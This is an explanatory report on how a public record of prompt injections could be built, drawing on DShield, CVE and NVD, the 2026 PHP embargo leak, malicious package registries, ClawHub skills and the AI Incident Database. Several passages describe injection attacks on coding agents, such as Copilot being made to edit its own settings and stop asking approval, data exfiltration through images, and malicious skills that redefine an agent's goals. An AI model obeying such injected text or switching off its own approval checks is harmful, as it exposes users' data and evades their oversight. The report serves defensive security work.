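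Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an AI hacking agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included specific clues, and 19% of the time without them. A decoy agent that always visited from the same addresses or never completed a purchase would give similar clues.

### Summaries that reveal who reported

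Attackers who can read the reports may not need such clues. Bethencourt and colleagues showed that DShield's public summaries could reveal the locations of its sensors, even though contributors' names never appeared in them.

The attacker sends harmless connection attempts to large groups of addresses, using a different and normally quiet port for each group. A few hours later, DShield's summary shows activity on some of those ports, so the attacker knows that the corresponding groups contain sensors. The attacker drops the other groups, divides the remaining ones into smaller groups and repeats the process. Laboratories use a similar method to run fewer blood tests, testing mixed samples from many people and retesting individuals only when a mixture is positive.

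Bethencourt and colleagues simulated this attack with DShield's real address list. An attacker with the combined capacity of about 250 home cable connections would have found all 687,340 addresses in less than five days. With a dozen connections, it would have taken 34 days. The attacker could then avoid the sensors when releasing a worm, or flood them with meaningless traffic. The damage would be nearly permanent, because organisations can't easily change their addresses and a project like DShield can't quickly recruit new volunteers.

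A record of injections would be easier to exploit in this way, because text can carry much more information than a port number. An attacker could send a slightly different wording to each of a thousand companies and see which wordings the record published. One round would be enough to identify many of the companies and decoys that report. The attacker could then avoid them or send them misleading examples. If reports fell as a result, people reading the record would think there were fewer attacks.

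An attacker who knows which target received which wording can identify the reporter even if the record omits the reporter's name. Publishing only a hash of the text doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can compute the same hash. Every defence that helps also makes the record less useful.

Delaying publication slows an attacker who needs repeated rounds, so it would have seriously hindered someone mapping DShield. It does much less against an attacker who needs only one round and can wait for the answer. The delay also leaves other companies without a warning until the report is published.

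Aggregation means publishing totals or general descriptions instead of individual reports. A record could publish a template with names, numbers and links removed, which would hide the simplest marks. But an attacker can also mark a text by changing ordinary words, so the operators might have to paraphrase it, and evaluators could then no longer rerun the attack. Bethencourt and colleagues considered publishing only lists of the most common attacks, but pointed out that attackers could stay off them by keeping their activity low.

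The operators could also wait to publish a text until several contributors had reported it. An attacker who sent a unique wording to each company would then never see any of them published. But rare attacks, including those aimed at a single company, would also be left out. That could be a large loss, since many of the templates in the largest web scan occurred only once. The rule also fails if the attacker can pose as contributors. With a minimum of three, the attacker could report each wording from two fake accounts, and its publication would show that the real recipient had reported it too. The operators would therefore have to count only contributors whose identity they had checked.

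Random omission discards some reports before anyone compiles the summary. Bethencourt and colleagues give the example of dropping four out of five, which would force an attacker to send about 20 probes to each address to be 99% sure of detecting a sensor there. Large outbreaks would still be visible, and attackers could not be sure of staying out of the summary by attacking rarely, as they could with a list of only the most common attacks. However, an injection with only three reports would be missing from the summary about half the time. Estimates of coverage would also be less reliable. If PhishTank and the company had each independently dropped four fifths of their sites, the number in common would have fallen from 5,711 to about 230. That is still enough for an estimate, but two small collections of injections with ten in common would probably be left with none.

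Decoys need less of this protection than companies do, because their operators can replace them. A new email address costs almost nothing, but a company can't change its staff's addresses every time it reports an attack. A record could therefore publish data from decoys sooner and in more detail. Operators would still have to replace the decoys regularly, and a new address may take a while to attract more than ordinary spam.

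## CVE and the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, where publication is timed

Delaying a report can protect the people who sent it, as with DShield's sensors. In software security, a delay is usually meant to give users time to get a fix before attackers learn about the flaw. Three public lists depend on that timing.

### Three lists and what each adds

CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives every publicly known flaw a number so that people know they are discussing the same one. CISA, which sponsors the programme, explains that software companies, open-source projects and research groups can assign numbers within an agreed area. A published record needs only the number, a description and one public reference. An organisation can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret and fill in the record later. If a record turns out to be wrong, its number stays on the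 list, marked as rejected, whereas PhishTank overwrote its old verdicts.

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Its analysts then add details such as a severity score and the affected product versions, a step NIST calls enrichment. Companies feed these details into software that identifies which of their machines need a patch. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) gives NIST's figure of about 300,000 users in a single month.

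CISA's catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities is much shorter. A flaw has to meet three conditions to enter it:

1. It has a CVE number.
2. There is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it.
3. Affected organisations can take some clear action, usually installing an update.

US federal civilian agencies then have to deal with the flaw, normally within two weeks.

The second condition is the most useful one for a record of injections because it concerns what someone did rather than how bad the result might be. Severity is hard to agree on: when the Inspector General's staff scored the same flaws independently, their scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check every score, so they probably agree more often. Evidence of an attack leaves less room for opinion. CISA counts an attack on a honeypot as an attempt,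 so an injection that reached a decoy agent's inbox could count, although no real user was at risk. However, CISA requires that the attacker meant to succeed, which is often unclear for the injections that web scans find.

### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the product's maker, usually with a demonstration. The maker reproduces the problem, reserves a CVE number and writes a fix. If other companies package or host the software, they receive the fix early under an embargo, a set period in which they may prepare but not publish. On an agreed date, everyone releases the fix, and the maker publishes the CVE record with advice for users. The researcher may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks while people update.

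A maker who expects the researcher to stay silent has little reason to hurry, so many researchers set a deadline after which they will publish the flaw. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker fixes the flaw in that time, Project Zero allows another 30 days for users to install the fix (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). It has long set a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

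Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it. The notice lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no details of the flaw. *Reporting Transparency*, Google Project Zero's public list of these notices, includes a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Willis (2025) explains that the notices are meant to shorten the delay between a supplier's fix and its arrival on users' devices. When a chip company fixes its driver, phone owners remain exposed until the phone's maker adopts the fix and the owners install it. Agents have a similar supply chain, from the developer of the model to the company that builds a product on it.

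### What happens to attacks after publication

Bilge and Dumitraș's *Before We Knew It* (2012) is the classic evidence that publication brings more attacks. They searched records of the files that 11 million computers had downloaded and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before the flaws were public. These attacks had lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. Afterwards, their volume grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

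That factor is so large partly because the attacks began on a very small scale, often against only a few targets. It also includes failed attacks, and many of the later targets may already have had the patch. Attackers had thought each of the 18 flaws worth exploiting in secret, so a typical flaw may attract far less interest.

More recent figures suggest that attackers now often don't wait for publication. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reported evidence that nearly a third of the flaws it added to its list in the first half of 2025 were exploited on or before the day their CVE records appeared. In those cases, secrecy had already failed to protect someone. But the figure doesn't show how many people were attacked before publication and how many after, and Bilge and Dumitraș's results suggest that many more can be attacked after.

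### The PHP leak of October 2026

Word of two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites, recently got out just before the fix. The flaws could let a stranger run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024. Every possible fix had serious drawbacks, nobody knew of a working attack, and the security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't choose. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying problem, and Calif's report showed that attackers could use it to take over a server.

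The fix changed 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). Close to 100 companies and projects prepared for a release on 22 October. On 20 October, the two CVE numbers and screenshots of an attack tool spread on social media. Calif had also published a video of its demonstration by mistake (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). PHP brought the release forward a day to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but couldn't release immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix.

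Chainguard, a company that distributes ready-made software packages, didn't wait and published fixed versions at 07:41 that morning. Anyone could then compare them with the old versions to find the flaw, while most PHP users still had no fix.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that several security companies had confirmed exploits in the wild, and that the usual guidelines allow early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that people had only been "probing, trying to exploit" and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. Barnes agrees with Adermann, because someone is always probing, and no embargo would hold if that justified early release.

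The two men may have disagreed more about what counts as exploitation than about the facts. CISA's definitions count a failed attack as exploitation, but not scanning for vulnerable servers. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one attempt four days before the patches. An embargo agreement should therefore specify whether a failed attempt is enough to end it, and who decides.

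*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports no initial wave of mass break-ins by 30 October, a better outcome than many had feared. However, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of mass activity to shortly after the release. The two accounts can both be right if most of these attempts failed.

This doesn't show that leaks are harmless. The flaws were hard to exploit, the biggest hosts had the fix early, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Whittaker credits both luck and the embargo, which largely held.

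The rumours also contained poor advice for defenders. The most repeated tip, switching off a setting for tracking uploads, helped with only one of the two flaws. For the other, the first stopgap in PHP's advisory was to remove the memory limit on requests, which Daubois didn't find in any of the write-ups. If a record of injections holds reports under embargo, it should have a short, correct notice ready for each in case it leaks.

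Lorenc also says that on 16 October one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the same flaw on its own that night by giving a leading AI model a basic prompt. Knowing which product to examine may have been much of the help it needed. Project Zero's notices give the same kind of hint, and attackers have similar models. Such a hint helps less with a huge product such as macOS, and Chainguard's staff are experts, but long embargoes and early notices both look riskier than they did in 2025.

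### Why injections fit this model badly

An embargo keeps a flaw secret from attackers who don't yet know about it, but at least one attacker already knows about any injection found in the wild. If any exploitation ended an embargo, a record of such injections could never use one. Other attackers may still learn from publication, so a delay can be worthwhile, but the case for it is weaker than for a flaw that no one has exploited.

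There is also often no patch to wait for. In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on AI products, most of them coding agents. Willison (2025) summarises the first 15 in *The Summer of Johann* and gives CVE numbers for two. One was in Cursor, a coding tool that could draw diagrams containing images from outside addresses, so loading an image could send private data to an attacker. The other was in GitHub Copilot, where an injection could make the agent edit its own settings and stop asking the user before running commands. In both cases, a developer could identify a specific feature and fix it.

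It would be harder to do that for Devin, another coding agent, because running commands is much of what a coding agent is for. Rehberger found that Devin had no protection against injections that ran commands. Willison reports that makers had left an alarming number of the problems unfixed after 90 or 120 days, and thinks this was mostly because a fix would have made the product much less useful. Some of the other 13 reports may have received CVE numbers that Willison doesn't list, so two is a minimum.

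EchoLeak, the flaw that Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, received a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, but it fails the other two conditions for CISA's catalogue. There is no evidence that attackers exploited it, and customers had no action to take because Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. If a record of injections also required a remedy that users could apply, it would exclude many of the attacks they most need to hear about, because those attacks have no remedy yet.

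A CVE number identifies a fault in a product, not the text that exploits it. Attackers can exploit one fault with many different texts, and one text may work on products from several makers. A public record would therefore need to give each injection its own number and link it to any CVE numbers that apply.

A shared release date is also harder to agree on when there are many makers. PHP's distributors were all waiting for the same patch, but ten makers of agents would each need a different change, at a different time. If each had an independent 90% chance of finishing within 90 days, the chance that all ten would finish in time would be about 35%. Waiting for the slowest would leave everyone else's users without a warning, so the deadline for publication should be counted from the date of the report and should hold even if some makers aren't ready.

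### What can take the place of a patch

Delaying publication is useful only while it gives someone time to protect users. Three events can protect them from an injection, and each justifies a different delay: someone removes the page, security companies distribute a detection rule, or a developer changes the model or the harness.

Taking the page down is usually the quickest fix. If the record published the address of a live attack, curious people and their agents would visit it. Once the page is gone, the address is much safer to publish, and companies can use it to check whether their own agents visited it. The record's operators should save a copy of the page, then contact the site's owner, or the hosting company if the owner is the attacker. In the largest web scan, however, most injections were in the site's own content, and an owner who put up a protest notice has no reason to take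 it down, so there is no removal to wait for before publishing. Removal also doesn't affect copies of the text elsewhere.

A detection rule can protect people against those copies. According to Barnes (2026), in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, the PHP team worked with Cloudflare and other companies that filter web traffic so that rules covering sites that were slow to patch could be ready before release day. The maintainers of a record could likewise send a payload to companies that filter web pages and email, a few days before publishing it. Attackers can reword the text to get past the filter, so a rule justifies only a short delay, and once the rule is in use there is less reason to withhold the payload.

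A change to the harness comes closest to a patch. Rehberger found that Claude Code would run certain network commands without asking the user, and that an injection could use them to send out data. Requiring approval for those commands makes that attack much harder, however the injection is worded. A change to the model usually only makes it obey injections less often, so someone has to measure the difference. Users of other products built on the model also remain exposed until those products adopt the new version.

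Users can sometimes protect themselves before the maker has finished a fix. PHP published a third, related flaw on 23 October and advised users to switch off the upload setting until the next regular release. On 19 November, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP had announced the fix but not yet released it. Volker Dusch, who works on security for the PHP Foundation, considered this flaw minor compared with the first two, which made early publication easier to justify. Users of an agent might similarly switch off its payment tool or require approval for every message it sends.

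These events suggest the following timetable, with periods borrowed from Project Zero.

| Kind of injection | Who hears first | When the record publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Prank or protest that depends on no particular product | Nobody | Once a reviewer has checked it |
| Attempted theft or destruction that depends on no particular product | Site owner or host, and filter companies | When the page is gone or the rules are in use, and after seven days at the latest |
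| Attack that depends on a fixable fault in one product | The product's maker, then filter companies | A warning with advice for users within seven days; the exact text 30 days after the fix, or 90 days after the report if there is no fix |

Nobody has tested these periods on injections, and seven days is a compromise. Even a day is too long for people who receive the same injection by email, but a maker can rarely change a product and check the result in a day. In the last case, publishing a warning first and the text later avoids some of this conflict, provided the warning doesn't reveal the attack.

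### More reports than people to read them

Any timetable fails if nobody reads the reports. In February 2024, the contract for the analysts who enrich records in the NVD lapsed, and the work almost stopped. NIST hired a contractor again in May and promised to clear the backlog, then about 13,000 flaws, by the end of September. The Inspector General calculated that meeting this deadline would have required processing 6,200 flaws a month. NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025, the backlog was over 27,000.

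The analysts enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But submissions had grown by 263% since 2020, and in early 2026 they were almost a third higher than a year before.

In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every flaw in its vulnerability database. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists three groups that still get priority: flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws affecting federal systems and flaws in critical software. Other new flaws are published without the added details unless someone requests them. NIST moved the backlog of flaws from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which describes their status more accurately but leaves them unanalysed.

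NIST did not always enrich priority flaws quickly. The Inspector General examined 226 flaws that CISA had added to its catalogue and found that NIST took more than one weekday to enrich 34% of them. The Inspector General set the one-weekday standard itself because NIST had never defined what counted as on time. A record of prompt injections should set its own time limits before it opens, at least for attempted theft.

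A prompt injection record could also avoid some of NIST's work. Scoring severity and listing affected products took about 80% of its analysts' time on each flaw, although by August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVE records were including a severity score. CISA had been publishing most of the same details since May 2024, but NIST didn't use them until March 2025 because its system couldn't show who had supplied each one. A record that stores the source of every label from the start can publish a security company's label under that company's name and leave its own reviewers free for disputed cases.

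The CVE list is also at risk of losing its funding. In April 2025, MITRE, the non-profit that runs the list, warned that its government contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it only at the last moment. A smaller record with one sponsor could disappear if that sponsor stopped paying. If anyone could download a full copy of the published entries, somebody else could at least continue the record.

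AI has added to the load by making reports easier to write. Between July and mid-October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce the problem before giving a verdict. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 because of a flood of poor AI-written reports. A bounty pays researchers for real flaws, so sending in guesses can be worthwhile when a report takes almost no effort to write.

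A record that paid nothing would avoid that incentive. Its operators shouldn't refuse AI-written reports altogether, since AI-assisted audits also found PHP's worst flaws. They could ask for a saved page instead of a long explanation, and have a program check that the text is at the address before a person reads anything.

That check is also easy to pass. Someone faking a software flaw has to produce an attack that appears to work, but someone faking an injection in the wild only has to put text on their own website and report it. An AI could do this thousands of times. Reviewers would also need to know how old the site is, whether it has real visitors and whether anyone else has reported it.

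## Records of malicious software packages and agent skills

Reviewers of malicious software packages have an advantage over reviewers of web pages because every package comes from a registry that holds the exact files and records which account uploaded them. A package is ready-made code that programmers build into their own software. The most widely used registries include npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Registries of agent skills work in much the same way. Malicious skills are the closest counterpart to web injections.

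### How attackers abuse a registry

Anyone can open an account and publish a package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports 700 to 800 new projects there a day, and most malware arrives as a new package. Some attackers choose a name that differs from a popular package's name by a letter or two (typosquatting). Others give a public package the same name as one a company uses internally, and a badly configured computer installs the public one (dependency confusion). The malicious code often runs during installation.

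Attackers can reach far more people by stealing a maintainer's publishing key. In 2026 someone used a stolen key to release malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. The first report reached PyPI 79 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked the versions 72 minutes later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

PyPI automatically quarantined malicious versions of another package, telnyx, after reports from a group of trusted reporters, to whom it gives extra weight. The quarantine came almost two hours after the first report. PyPI's staff had acted faster on LiteLLM, perhaps because more people were looking at that package.

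### What an entry contains

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has kept a public repository of reports on malicious software packages since 2023. It opened with over 15,000 reports. Brown and Kadouri (2023) list its first sources as OpenSSF's own analysis project, the security company Checkmarx, and GitHub, the code-hosting site that owns npm.

Each case gets an identifier that starts with MAL and a file in the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format, which programs can read because every detail has a fixed place. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) shows how a program can send the names and versions of a computer's packages to the OSV database and get back any matching entries.

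A typical entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-6582* (2026), covers an npm package that posed as a helper for OpenAI's agent software. It lists 25 versions, hashes of the suspicious files and the time each report arrived. According to Amazon's description, the package collected email addresses, cloud account names and similar details during installation, but had a filter to skip lines containing credentials. GitHub's description, which arrived eight days later, is a standard warning to treat the whole computer as compromised and replace every secret on it. The entry attributes each description to its source, so readers can see that GitHub's more alarming advice isn't based on anything specific to this package.

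Reviewers label packages by what they do, whatever their authors say about them. In July 2026 one account published 19 packages that it described as authorised security research. OSV's *MAL-2026-10953* (2026) still classifies one of them as malicious, because it sent details of the user's computer to an anonymous address without consent and nobody could verify the claim. Reviewers of prompt injections could give just as little weight to an author's stated purpose.

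The repository probably holds between 188,550 and 256,737 malicious packages. AWS, Amazon's cloud division and the largest contributor, had identified the lower number by 13 May 2026, according to its *Amazon Inspector Security Research* (2026). The higher number counts all npm and PyPI entries in a later copy of OSV's *Vulnerability Database*, including ordinary security flaws.

About 80% of the packages in AWS's total come from a single campaign. In November 2025, AWS reported over 150,000 packages connected to tea.xyz, a system that rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens. People had flooded npm with packages to collect the rewards, which is a very different abuse from stealing passwords.

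Such campaigns may also explain much of the disagreement between commercial counts. The security company Sonatype counted 454,648 new malicious packages in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages*. Its competitor ReversingLabs counted a little over 10,000 that year, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). AWS found about 15 times that many in the token campaign alone, so ReversingLabs can't have counted those packages individually.

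### The entries that OSV withdrew

On 26 May 2026 a malware entry appeared for FastAPI, a popular Python package for building web services. OSV's *MAL-2026-4750* (2026) shows that AWS objected to a new optional dependency, a second package that users would install with FastAPI. The documentation didn't mention it, and its name resembled FastAPI's own. AWS based the malware label on these two facts, which it considered dangerous whatever the second package contained. The entry lasted about seven hours.

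OSV withdrew 157 of AWS's reports in all. Another of these concerned OpenIRF, whose author had mistyped a dependency's name and so pointed users to a known typosquat. AWS calls this a packaging error in OSV's *MAL-2026-4761* (2026). The danger to users may have been real, but a vulnerability warning would have fitted better than "malicious code".

Accounts of the cause differ. daily.dev, summarizing an article by the security company Socket, blames an automated feed that had passed on AWS's reports since October 2025 without human validation. But AWS says it combines automated detection with analyst review, and OpenSSF's *How to contribute* requires a review of every submission. Paul McCarty, co-founder of the community database OpenSourceMalware, said on its podcast that it wasn't clear what either side had checked. He also relayed AWS's explanation that some new detection rules were too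 sensitive. That explanation fits AWS's totals, which include no PyPI packages before the week of 11 May.

The 157 errors are less than 0.1% of AWS's reports, but this rate makes the feed look more reliable than it was because most of the reports came from the token campaign, where one judgement covered a huge number of packages. AWS made only 619 reports in April 2026. If most of the errors came from the new rules, the recent error rate was far higher than 0.1%. McCarty also found real malware among the withdrawn entries, and AWS had to start restoring some.

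A withdrawn entry keeps its number, source and original text, so outsiders can study the mistake. But the FastAPI entry still has the title "Malicious code in fastapi" and gives no reason for the withdrawal. An older withdrawn entry, OSV's *MAL-2024-2659* (2024), gives a faulty import as the reason. Weak entries remained after the May clean-up. Hacktron's *os-ulid-void @3.0.2* (2026) reproduces one that was still on OSV's site on 10 July. The entry labels a package malicious, although its description mentions no verified way for the code to do harm.

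GitHub uses the repository to warn programmers, so it had to plan for bad data. *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that GitHub publishes these warnings without human review because malware may be stealing passwords during a review. If an import would create more entries than a set limit, it stops and publishes nothing until someone has checked it. GitHub also records which repository change each entry came from, and can undo a whole import at once.

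The limit would catch a flood of false reports but would miss a lone false report about FastAPI. To catch that, someone would have to check reports about very popular packages before they are published. The check would have to be fast, since a real compromise of such a package also does the most harm.

GitHub also contributes to the repository, and more than half of the new npm reports each month are its own. It can skip them because each entry has a field for its origin. Without that field, GitHub might mistake its own reports for confirmation from a second source.

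### Three ways to hold dangerous code

OpenSSF's entries describe malicious code but don't include it. A company can use them to block the listed versions, search its computers for files with the listed hashes and look for connections to the listed addresses. But it can't use them to test whether its detector would catch the same code under a new name. Researchers also can't recheck whether a package was malicious, because registries usually delete it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) studied 12 attacks with 41 malicious releases and had to reconstruct details such as removal times from advisories and other write-ups, inferring some of them.

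The *malicious software packages dataset* from Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, includes the packages' code. It stores each package as an encrypted ZIP file and gives the password in the instructions. The encryption makes it harder to run a sample by accident but isn't meant to restrict access. Encrypting stored prompt injections would also keep an agent from reading them by accident.

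Developers can use these samples to test a detector on real malware, and researchers can use them to dispute a label. SafeDep's *Analysis of 5000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* describes a company using them to evaluate its scanner, partly because many of the packages were no longer in the registries. Datadog says that people have vetted every sample, according to a copy of its description on Ecosyste.ms. But Datadog finds most of them with its own tool, GuardDog, so the collection favours malware that GuardDog recognises, and a similar scanner will get an inflated score. Attackers can also download the samples, reuse the code and see which tricks Datadog has noticed.

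The Backstabber's Knife Collection is an academic dataset whose maintainers release samples only to researchers who apply and are approved. It began with 174 packages that its creators analysed by hand. By the time of *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), it could supply 2,113 malicious npm package versions, compared with 935 from Datadog.

An approved researcher can run the same tests as with Datadog's samples, but a volunteer or a small company may not qualify, and anyone who wants to check the results needs approval too. Vetting also achieves little if attackers can get the same code elsewhere, so it makes more sense for a technique that few people have seen than for a package that thousands downloaded before its removal.

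### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is mainly a text file of instructions. In the ClawHub snapshot that Koc and colleagues studied, only about 10% of skills included code files. When a skill's description seems to fit the task, the agent loads the full text and treats it as guidance. The agent therefore trusts a malicious skill's instructions from the start, whereas an attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to trick the agent into trusting them.

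*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that publishing a skill on ClawHub required only its text file and an account more than a week old. In a campaign that security researchers named ClawHavoc, attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated the download counts and ratings of their own skills. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how fake error messages led users to paste in a command that installed a program for stealing browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

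*MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% told the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Most were therefore ordinary malware with persuasive text attached, and some of that text addressed the user instead of the agent. A few were closer to injections, including two that tried to redefine the agent's identity and goals.

It is hard to decide which skills count as injections because people install skills for the agent to follow. A skill becomes an injection when it makes the agent do something the user didn't agree to. Reviewers would have to compare each skill's stated purpose with its instructions to the agent.

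Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary widely. *ASTELD* cites figures from the security companies Koi and Bitdefender, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites one from a third company, Antiy. OpenSourceMalware keeps its own list. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) narrowed a copy of the whole marketplace to 2,473 candidates, then confirmed 627 by running them and reviewing them by hand.

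| Who counted | Date in 2026 | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
| Antiy | 5 February | not given | at least 1,184 | unknown |
| Bitdefender | after Koi | over 10,700 | over 824 | about 8% |
| OpenSourceMalware | end of March | not given | over 700 | unknown |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |

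The share could have fallen even if attackers hadn't lost interest, because the marketplace grew more than twentyfold between the first count and the last, and Koc and colleagues' snapshot covers only skills that were still public. The 206 skills they counted also include a browser skill that promotes bypassing websites' bot detection, which may not harm the person who installs it.

Some percentages may use the wrong total. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, but Bitdefender found a similar number of malicious skills among more than 10,700. TechInformed reports that the company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills around the time of the first audits, so the 20% may come from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier registry size. Snyk's figure of 283 skills is not comparable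 with either count, because it counts skills with flaws that expose passwords or keys, whether or not anyone intended harm.

Copies also affect the counts. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, counting a skill again each time an attacker republished it under another name or account. It doesn't present 76 as a total, because its researchers didn't have time to review everything their detector flagged. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two accounts published 88% of the confirmed cases, so a count of attackers would be far smaller than a count of skills. The largest account in that paper had 354 skills, but Antiy attributed 677 to a single account, and the published figures don't show why the two counts differ.

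This concentration also limits what a detector can learn from the skills. *MalSkillBench* therefore adds generated attacks to the real ones but analyses the two groups separately. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) merges 7,505 malicious skills from real and artificial sources, which is useful for testing but provides little evidence of what attackers usually do.

### Scanning skills before and after publication

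ClawHub began scanning skills with VirusTotal after the first attacks. OpenClaw packs each skill into a ZIP file in a standard way, so that identical skills produce the same hash, and looks up the hash at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no AI analysis of the skill, OpenClaw uploads the file. A language model then examines the skill's instructions and any code. ClawHub approves skills judged harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans everything daily, and publishers can appeal by email.

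OpenClaw warns that a carefully written injection won't appear in a database of known threats. Daily scans help when detectors improve, but they may miss a skill that sends the agent to an outside web page, because the attacker can change the page without changing the skill. Information about the publisher can help catch some of what scanners miss. Koc and colleagues found that 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts were based on details such as the skill's origin and moderation history, with no alarm from any of the three scanners.

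It is unclear how quickly ClawHub removed the malicious skills it found. The Decoder reports that the account hightower6eu had published more than 300 skills and that VirusTotal found malware in all of them. The April copy of the marketplace still contained 354 of that account's skills, though their downloads may have been blocked. By 15 July they were gone, and only 23 of the 627 confirmed malicious skills still appeared in ClawHub's public data. Looking up one of the other 604 would not have shown why it had disappeared. OpenSourceMalware's database is the closest thing to a public list of such skills.

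### Tool servers

An agent can also get tools from an outside server, often through MCP, the standard that GreyNoise's decoys imitated. The server sends a description of each tool, which the agent reads to decide when and how to use it. A malicious operator can put an injection in the description from the start, or add one later, once users trust the server.

There are no good figures on how often this happens. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) notes that earlier research mostly analysed possible weaknesses or built malicious servers for experiments. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found about 640 active servers on the internet in July 2026 and tested 414 for security flaws, but did not look for malicious operators. Censys estimated in May that there were more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses, so the survey probably covered only a small part of the servers.

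If a developer distributes the server's software as a package, a registry has a copy of every version. If the operator runs it remotely, the descriptions can change without a new version and differ between visitors. A record would then need a copy of the descriptions saved when an agent receives them, as with a web page.

### What a registry operator can do

When PyPI quarantines a release, nobody can install it from PyPI, but removing an injection from the open web requires persuading each site's owner or host. Even registry removals are incomplete, because copies of malicious packages can survive on mirrors (sites that duplicate a registry) and attackers can republish them from new accounts.

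Registries also make it possible to warn people who have already installed a malicious package. Software projects usually keep exact lists of the packages they use, and GitHub's alert service, Dependabot, checks these lists against known malware for owners who turn on alerts. A web page has no comparable list of the agents that have read it. A company could get part of the same benefit by logging the address and hash of everything its agents read, then checking the log against new entries in a shared record.

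The operator can also keep a copy of the evidence after blocking public access, because the attacker had to upload the files to publish them. On the open web, whoever reports the injection has to save a copy.

Finally, users of a registry can wait a few days before installing a new release, which an agent that handles email can't do with new messages. PyPI recommends that programmers set their tools to ignore versions less than, for example, three days old, except for urgent security fixes. Douglas expects scanners and researchers to catch most malicious packages within 24 hours. The delay only helps if someone examines new releases in the meantime, and 13 of the reports about LiteLLM came from concerned users.

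## AI incident databases and confidential reporting

When a prompt injection hijacks an agent in someone's inbox, no registry keeps a copy of it. The only evidence may be a log that neither the user nor the agent's maker wants to publish, so public databases of AI incidents depend on incidents that others have already written about. Private exchanges for sharing incident reports can hold more, but few people have access to them.

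### How the AI Incident Database builds a case

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, covers events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Anyone can submit a published report, usually a news article. An editor decides whether it describes a new event or one already in the database. Each new event gets a number and a short description, and editors file later reports about it under the same number.

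*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes the database's original design and explains why one incident number can hold many reports. Accounts of an event change as people learn more, and journalists use different words, so a search is more likely to find an incident that has several reports. The founders gave incidents no titles because they expected companies and non-profits to disagree about the wording. The database has since added them.

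A record of injections could file sightings under a template in much the same way. But the editors of the AI Incident Database usually have articles but not logs. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, technical details and the extent of harm is unavoidable. For example, the entry on Cline can only relay reports that an injection was one step in the attack.

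### Which events get in

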